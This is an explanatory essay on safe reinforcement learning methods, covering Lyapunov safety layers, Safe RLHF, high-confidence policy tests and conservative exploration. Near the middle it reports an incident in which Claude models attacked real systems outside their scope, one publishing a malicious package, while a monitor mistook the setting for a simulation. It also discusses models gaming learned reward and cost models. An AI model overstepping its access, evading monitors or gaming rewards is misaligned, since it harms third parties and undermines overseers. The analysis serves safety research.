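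Action projection keeps a separate condition for each state. The network outputs an action, and a final "safety layer" changes it as little as possible to satisfy an approximate Lyapunov condition. For example, if the baseline drives at 0.5 metres per second, each extra metre per second adds 0.2 to the expected constraint cost, and the allowance is 0.05, the layer reduces any speed above 0.75 metres per second to 0.75.

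In simulated tasks such as running below a speed limit and collecting objects while avoiding bombs, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the constraint cost below its limit, while the Lagrangian method's cost stayed around the limit. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection, with fewer violations. The team tested its own parameter projection in place of CPO, without CPO's final check, so the results do not show how CPO itself would have performed.

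The guarantee failed in the most realistic task, in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal while keeping the total energy of its collisions under a limit. Every algorithm ended training above that limit, which Chow and colleagues attribute to estimation errors, randomness and an overly strict limit. The Lyapunov methods still reached the goal within the limit more often than the Lagrangian method, and they performed better in a larger building.

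The team then ran an action-projection policy on a real Fetch robot, which travelled 500 metres through an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. The robot avoided obstacles and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path, but it wobbled in a way it had not in simulation. The trial shows that the policy can work outside a simulator, but the team did not run a rival method on the real robot for comparison.

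Recent comparisons support the criticism of Lagrangian methods. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a Lagrangian method significantly violated its constraints during training, while CPO stayed safe. In *SB-TRPO* (2025), the probability of staying safe across seven tasks ranged from 0.45 to 0.86 for a Lagrangian method and from 0.77 to 1.0 for CPO, but CPO earned less reward on six of the tasks. *SteinGate* (2026), however, reports costs close to or above the limit for both kinds of method.

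The Lyapunov method's own performance is harder to judge. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) tests a new algorithm against CPO, a Lagrangian method and several others, but not against the Lyapunov method. CPO's results are only indirect evidence, since they apply to parameter projection much more than to the safety layer. The underlying idea is still in use. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) corrects a controller's actions with a learned Lyapunov function and describes itself as close to Chow's work.

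### What a limit on the average allows

The warehouse's narrow-aisle policy met the limit on average contacts despite its rare bad runs. The Lyapunov condition also concerns expected values, so it would not rule the policy out, but a CVaR limit would. The limit on average contacts also applies to each run separately, so with a limit of 5, a learner may cause up to 500,000 expected contacts over 100,000 training runs without ever using an unsafe policy.

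Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove a similar point about language models in *Beyond Average Safety*. Whatever threshold is set for unacceptable damage, a model can exceed it on a fraction of prompts and still meet a limit on average damage, as long as the limit is higher than that fraction times the threshold. For example, if the limit is 0.1 and the threshold is 1, a model could cause damage of 1.9 on 5% of prompts and none on the rest, for an average of 0.095.

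### Safe RLHF

Constrained MDPs entered language-model training with Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. Ordinary RLHF combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward, although a detailed answer to a request for criminal advice may be helpful and harmful at once. Safe RLHF separates the two in four steps:

1. Crowdworkers label each answer safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm, and rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.
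2. The researchers train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings.
3. They train a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, so that harmful answers tend to have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.
4. They train the language model to maximise reward subject to a limit on cost, with a Lagrange multiplier that rises when the average cost is too high.

Dai and colleagues first require every answer to stay under the harm limit. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limit the average harm instead. Harmless answers have negative harm scores, so they can cancel out harmful ones. For example, nine answers scoring −1 and one scoring 8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. A stricter limit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

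Alpaca-7B, a small language model, went through three rounds of training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its answers to the evaluation prompts harmful before training and 2.45% afterward. Its answers also became more helpful. In a separate test, the adjustable multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed penalties. Part of the drop in harmful answers may come from better data, since the researchers collected new adversarial prompts before the second and third rounds.

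Dai and colleagues credit the objective in Safe RLHF to the paper on CVaR and chance constraints by Chow, Ghavamzadeh, Lucas Janson and Marco Pavone, and do not cite the 2018 Lyapunov paper. They kept the constraint and the Lagrange multiplier but left out the measures of tail risk. Because it relies on the multiplier, their method can exceed the limit on expected harm during training. This matters less for a chatbot whose unfinished versions answer only researchers and crowdworkers than it would for an agent that acts on real systems while it learns.

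### What the successors changed

Several later papers keep reward and cost separate and change how the constraint works. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the scheme, including its multiplier, to multimodal models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that training three models takes too much memory and computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the language model generates text, without retraining the model.

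Others try to strengthen the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses a framework from Philip Thomas and colleagues to replace the plain average with a statistical guarantee, but it still relies on a learned cost model to identify harmful answers.

Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes a safe answer much less likely. When a training step would break the limit, their algorithm makes the smallest correction that prevents it, much as the 2019 safety layer does for a robot's actions. They tested it on three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and report that it consistently outperformed existing defences. In the main experiment, half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. The guarantee assumes exact gradients, and small training batches can cause violations. A limit on the share of failures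 also doesn't account for how bad each failure is.

### Costs that nobody wrote down

A constraint covers only the costs that someone has specified or a model has learned, and learned costs can be wrong. In Dai and colleagues' third round, the cost model misclassified about one test answer in seven. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) finds that Safe RLHF's cost model can flag harmless text for containing sensitive words and pass harmful text that avoids them. A language model trained against such a cost could therefore meet the limit by avoiding those words while still producing harmful text.

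An incident outside Ghavamzadeh's work is a harder test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Claude models that attacked real systems during security exercises. The prompts did not list the systems in scope and falsely stated that the models had no internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

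A constraint with a cost based on the model's written reasoning would probably have failed, because that reasoning led one of Anthropic's monitors to classify the setting as a simulation. A cost on every connection to a machine outside an approved list would have registered the attack, but only if someone had written the list and logged traffic that the designers believed was impossible. Even then, a limit of one such run in a thousand would have been too loose, because Anthropic found only six runs, across the first three incidents, in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts.

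## Requiring statistical evidence before a new policy is used

The Lyapunov method changes the policy as it learns, and errors in its estimates can break the guarantee. A more cautious approach is to keep running the baseline, learn from its logs, and replace it only when those logs provide strong evidence for the new policy. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call an algorithm safe if the probability that it outputs a policy with an expected return below a chosen level is at most δ. The user chooses both δ and the level, which need not be the baseline's return.

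Even when it is, a δ of 5% does not mean that at most 5% of the policies the algorithm returns are worse than the ones they replace. Suppose 100 warehouses use the algorithm, and it finds a better policy for ten of them and a worse one for the other 90. If all ten better policies and 5% of the worse ones pass the test, the warehouses adopt 14.5 new policies on average, of which 4.5 are worse.

### Estimating a return from another policy's logs

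The evidence comes from importance sampling, which reweights old runs to estimate a new policy's average return. Suppose the warehouse robot makes one choice per run. The old policy goes north with probability 0.8 and east with probability 0.2, while the new policy's probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. On a scale from 0 to 1, a northern run returns 0.5 and an eastern run 0.8. The new policy goes north half as often and east three times as often, so each northern run in the logs is weighted by 0.5 and each eastern run by 3. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.68, which is exactly the new policy's average return.

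When a run contains several choices, the ratios multiply:

weighted return = G × (new probability of action 1 / old probability of action 1) × … × (new probability of action T / old probability of action T)

The estimate is correct on average, but individual values can be very large. Ratios of 1.5 at each of 20 steps multiply to about 3,325. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to compute a lower bound from an average, subtracts a margin proportional to the largest possible value. With 100,000 trajectories and a largest value of 3,325, that margin is about 12.9 at 95% confidence, although the true return cannot exceed 1.

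In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), the same three researchers cap the weighted returns, so that any value above c counts as c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true return. With n trajectories and a sample variance of V among the capped values, the bound is:

capped average − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n)

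A high cap makes the second term large, while a low cap discards too much of the return. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the trajectories to choose the cap c and computes the bound from the rest, because the proof requires a cap that does not depend on the data it is applied to.

Thomas and colleagues compared four bounds on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They used 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps. The average weighted return was 0.191, and the largest they saw was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion.

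| Method | 95% lower bound | How extreme values affect it |
|---|---|---|
| New bound | 0.154 | Limited by the cap |
| Anderson | 0.055 | Through the largest observed value |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 | Through the largest possible value, divided by n |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | Through the largest possible value, divided by √n |

Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the two negative bounds give no information. The best cap was around 100, which reduces the second term of the new bound to about 0.009. Anderson's bound is usable here, but it requires all trajectories to come from a single old policy.

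The team also used an Adobe advertising simulator similar to the one in the CVaR experiments. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one earned 0.086, about 12% more. With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's clicks per visitor was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement, and with 5 million it was 0.0803. The team then ran the new policy in the simulator for a million more trajectories, and the paper gives the resulting bound as "0.81", apparently a misprint for 0.081.

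The website behind the simulator had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect 2 million trajectories in about a week. A warehouse robot that makes 100 deliveries a day would need 55 years. Better estimators need fewer trajectories. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Thomas used a variant of importance sampling on a digital marketing problem and needed only 100,000 trajectories to get a lower bound of 0.447% on the new policy's click rate, which was higher than the 0.432% observed for the old policy.

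### Choosing and testing a new policy

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* turns the lower bound into a complete algorithm:

1. The user chooses the minimum acceptable return and δ.
2. The algorithm puts one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
3. It searches the training set for the policy with the highest predicted return among those it expects to pass the test. If it expects none to pass, it takes the one with the highest predicted lower bound.
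4. It computes that candidate's lower bound from the test set.
5. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the baseline stays in use.

The algorithm tests only one candidate because every extra test is another chance for a bad policy to pass. If it tested 20 bad policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

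With little data, the search often finds a candidate that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. One version of the algorithm therefore limits how far the candidate can move from the initial policy. At a setting of 0.5, for example, if the initial policy gives an action probability 0.4, the candidate must give it a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses the setting by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training set and checks the result on the rest.

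The capped bound holds without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it is very conservative. Thomas and colleagues also try two approximations. Student's t-test assumes that the average weighted return follows a normal distribution. The bootstrap resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies. Neither is strictly valid here, so the team calls algorithms that use them "semi-safe".

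The team compared the error rates by drawing samples from a skewed distribution with a known mean and computing 95% lower bounds, repeating this 100,000 times. The exact bound never exceeded the known mean. The t-test's error rate started below the permitted 5% and approached it as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5%. In a similar test with a million trials in Thomas's thesis, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

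On mountain car, the exact bound could certify an improved policy from 900 trajectories, or from 400 with cross-validation. The bootstrap could do so from as few as 50. With 5,000 trajectories, all three methods found an optimal policy.

Thomas and colleagues then ran the algorithm repeatedly, using each accepted policy to collect more data. The algorithm never accepted a bad policy in a small grid world or a digital marketing simulation, and its error rate on mountain car was below 0.6%. The marketing result is weak evidence because it covers only ten trials per method. A method with a 5% chance of error per trial would make no mistakes in ten trials about 60% of the time.

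Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) also use the approximate version in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*. Their driving system updates its policy only when a bootstrap lower bound exceeds the current policy's estimated return, and it falls back on hand-written rules when those appear better. They report a return 44.7% higher than that of a standard learning method when another car cuts in suddenly. A bootstrap bound cannot strictly guarantee the monotonic improvement they describe.

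### Where the guarantee weakens

Each round of improvement adds a chance of error. The 2015 paper stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this limit to kδ, which is 50% for ten rounds with δ at 5%. The limit would be 40% if the rounds were independent, but they share training data, and Thomas notes that nobody had shown whether the lower figure holds. Setting δ to 0.5% in each round keeps the total over ten rounds to at most 5%, but each round then needs about 60% more test trajectories for the same cap and variance.

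Even the corrected bound does not cover the version the team used in its experiments. The proven version discards its test data whenever it accepts a policy. The practical version keeps that data, even though it helped decide which policy ran next and so influenced later candidates. Thomas and colleagues argue that the resulting bias is small compared with how conservative the exact bound is. The low error rates support their argument, but the practical version's guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

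The logs must also come from an environment that behaves like the one in which the new policy will run. Thomas's thesis gives two examples where this fails, a robot whose parts have worn since it collected the data and bacteria that have become resistant to a treatment. In both cases the bound can be too optimistic, and more data from before the change does not help. Ghavamzadeh, Thomas and three co-authors addressed changing environments in a 2017 paper on "nonstationary decision problems".

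Another weakness is that the test cannot detect harm that the reward leaves out. Thomas recognised this in his thesis, quoting Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning that a goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek our goals. He knew of no specific remedy except adjusting the reward by trial and error, and he described his algorithms as a small part of the wider effort to make AI safe.

In 2019 Thomas and five co-authors, not including Ghavamzadeh, published a broader framework in *Science*. They called its methods Seldonian algorithms, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines one or more measures of undesirable behaviour, each with its own permitted probability of failure. The algorithm selects a candidate, tests it on separate data, and returns no solution if the candidate fails. The team applied the framework to gender bias in predictions of students' grades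 and to dangerously low blood sugar in simulated diabetes patients. The framework could give the warehouse its separate test for collisions but, like a constraint, it covers only the harms the user specifies.

### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

The 2015 algorithm accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, so one poorly understood part of the warehouse can block an improvement everywhere else. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, instead combine the two policies state by state. They use the logs to build a model of the environment, with a limit on the model's error for each action in each state. They then look for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the baseline:

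maximise over policies: the minimum over plausible models of (new return − baseline return)

The paper's most important choice is to evaluate both policies under the same model. In one of its examples, the baseline's return is between −10 and 10, depending on an uncertain state that both policies pass through. The new policy does the same there but earns one extra point elsewhere, so it is better by exactly 1 under every plausible model. A standard test still rejects it, because the new policy's return could be anywhere from −9 to 11, and the test compares its worst case of −9 with the baseline's best case of 10.

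Petrik and colleagues prove that solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so they propose an approximation that treats the model as exact for the baseline's own actions. This is reasonable when the baseline has produced plenty of data, but the guarantee does not cover any error that remains in those transitions. In a simulation of customers using a website, the approximation improved on the baseline even with little data. A policy computed as if the model were correct could be much worse than the baseline. The approximation also did best in most tests on buying and selling stored electricity, although those results average only five runs.

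The amount of data required remains a problem. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard formula for how many times each action must appear in the logs at each state. For a warehouse of 25 squares and four actions, with a discount factor of 0.9, a δ of 5% and a tolerated loss of one tenth of the maximum value, the formula requires about two million observations of each action on each square. Practitioners therefore often choose a smaller threshold by hand and lose the intended guarantee. The SPIBB method changes the baseline only where the data reach the threshold. Wienhöft and colleagues derive tighter bounds for SPIBB, so that the required number of observations grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of roughly in proportion to the number of states.

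### Exploring without falling too far behind

A baseline's logs may contain too little variety to show that anything else is better. Conservative exploration adds variety by letting the learner try new actions within its loss allowance α. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, study this for problems such as choosing ads, where the expected reward is a linear function of known features. At each round, their algorithm does the following:

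1. It finds all the reward functions that are consistent with the data so far.
2. It picks the action with the highest reward under the most optimistic of them.
3. It computes the learner's total, including that action, under the most pessimistic of them.
4. It takes the action if this total is high enough, and otherwise does what the baseline would do.

Suppose the baseline earns a reward of 1 per round, α is 0.1, and an untried action might earn nothing. The learner must follow the baseline for nine rounds before trying the action, so that its worst-case total of 9 is at least 90% of the baseline's 10. As it gathers data, its worst case improves and it needs the baseline less often. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the total reward lost to this caution stays below a constant, however long the learner runs. In an earlier method for simpler bandits, the bound on this loss grew with time.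 The condition holds with probability 1 − δ over all rounds together, whereas each repeated test in the 2015 algorithm adds another δ to the bound on the probability of failure.

Later work relaxed the assumptions. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which Ghavamzadeh wrote with Evrard Garcelon, Alessandro Lazaric and Matteo Pirotta, extends the idea from bandits to MDPs. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) examines whether a learner can do the same without building a model of the environment. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (2025), by Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, drops the requirement that costs be linear. Caution adds a term of about K(1 + 1/α) to the paper's strongest bound, where K is the number of actions, and this term also does not grow with time. On real-world data, their algorithm clearly outperformed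 the existing method while keeping its performance guarantee.

A limit on the running total lets a learner make a bad decision once its earlier results have built up a surplus. This suits advertising revenue better than medical treatment, where one patient's good result does not compensate another for a bad one. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) sets a stricter condition that the expected reward must reach the required fraction of the baseline's in every round. Under this condition, the learner in the example above could never try an action that might earn nothing.

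### When the reward is learned

In RLHF, even the reward is an estimate, and training too hard to maximise it can raise that estimate while making the results worse. Researchers call this alignment problem reward over-optimisation.

In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), including Ghavamzadeh, tested four existing reward models for image generators. They collected 27,500 images for 550 prompts, asked three people whether each image matched its prompt, and checked the reward models against those judgements. On prompts that specify a number of objects, a widely used model called ImageReward ranked a matching image above a non-matching one about 66% of the time (an average score of 0.657), compared with 50% for guessing.

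Their method, TextNorm, checks whether the reward model can distinguish the prompt from similar ones. For "a photo of two dogs", it also scores the image against prompts such as "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". With r₀ as the reward for the real prompt, r₁ to r_m as the rewards for the alternatives, and τ as a setting that controls how sharply the method separates them, the new reward is:

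exp(r₀/τ) / (exp(r₀/τ) + exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_m/τ))

Suppose τ is 1 and an image scores 2 for two dogs, 0 for three dogs and 0 for three cats. Its new reward is 0.79. If it instead scores 1.9 for three dogs, the reward falls to 0.49, because the model's scores barely distinguish two dogs from three. TextNorm also combines two reward models and, for some types of prompt, subtracts a penalty when they disagree.

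On the counting prompts, TextNorm scored 0.807, compared with 0.731 for the best single model. Much of the gain came from combining models. Across all prompts, the alternative wordings raised the score from 0.764 to 0.780, and adding a second reward model raised it to 0.822. Randomly chosen wordings lowered it to 0.641, so the method depends on anticipating the mistakes an image generator is likely to make.

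Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned an image generator, Stable Diffusion, with the new reward. After supervised fine-tuning, human judges preferred its images for matching the prompt about twice as often as those of the comparison models, and image quality was similar or slightly better. Reinforcement learning improved the match even more but reduced image quality. They suspect this is because they tuned TextNorm using judgements from annotators who had mainly assessed whether images matched their prompts. If so, this is a milder case of the same problem, in which stronger optimisation exploits whatever the reward leaves out.

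"Confidence" in this paper means a score that compares prompts. The paper does not give a probability δ of making the model worse, or a test that a fine-tuned model must pass before use. Adding the 2015 test with the same learned reward would show only that this reward had probably not fallen. The test would instead need human judgements of the new model's outputs, or of logged outputs that importance sampling could reweight.

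In a paper on language models presented in 2024, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models in an ensemble reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it, because the reward models can share the same errors. If they all give a bad answer a similarly high score, a penalty for disagreement has no effect.
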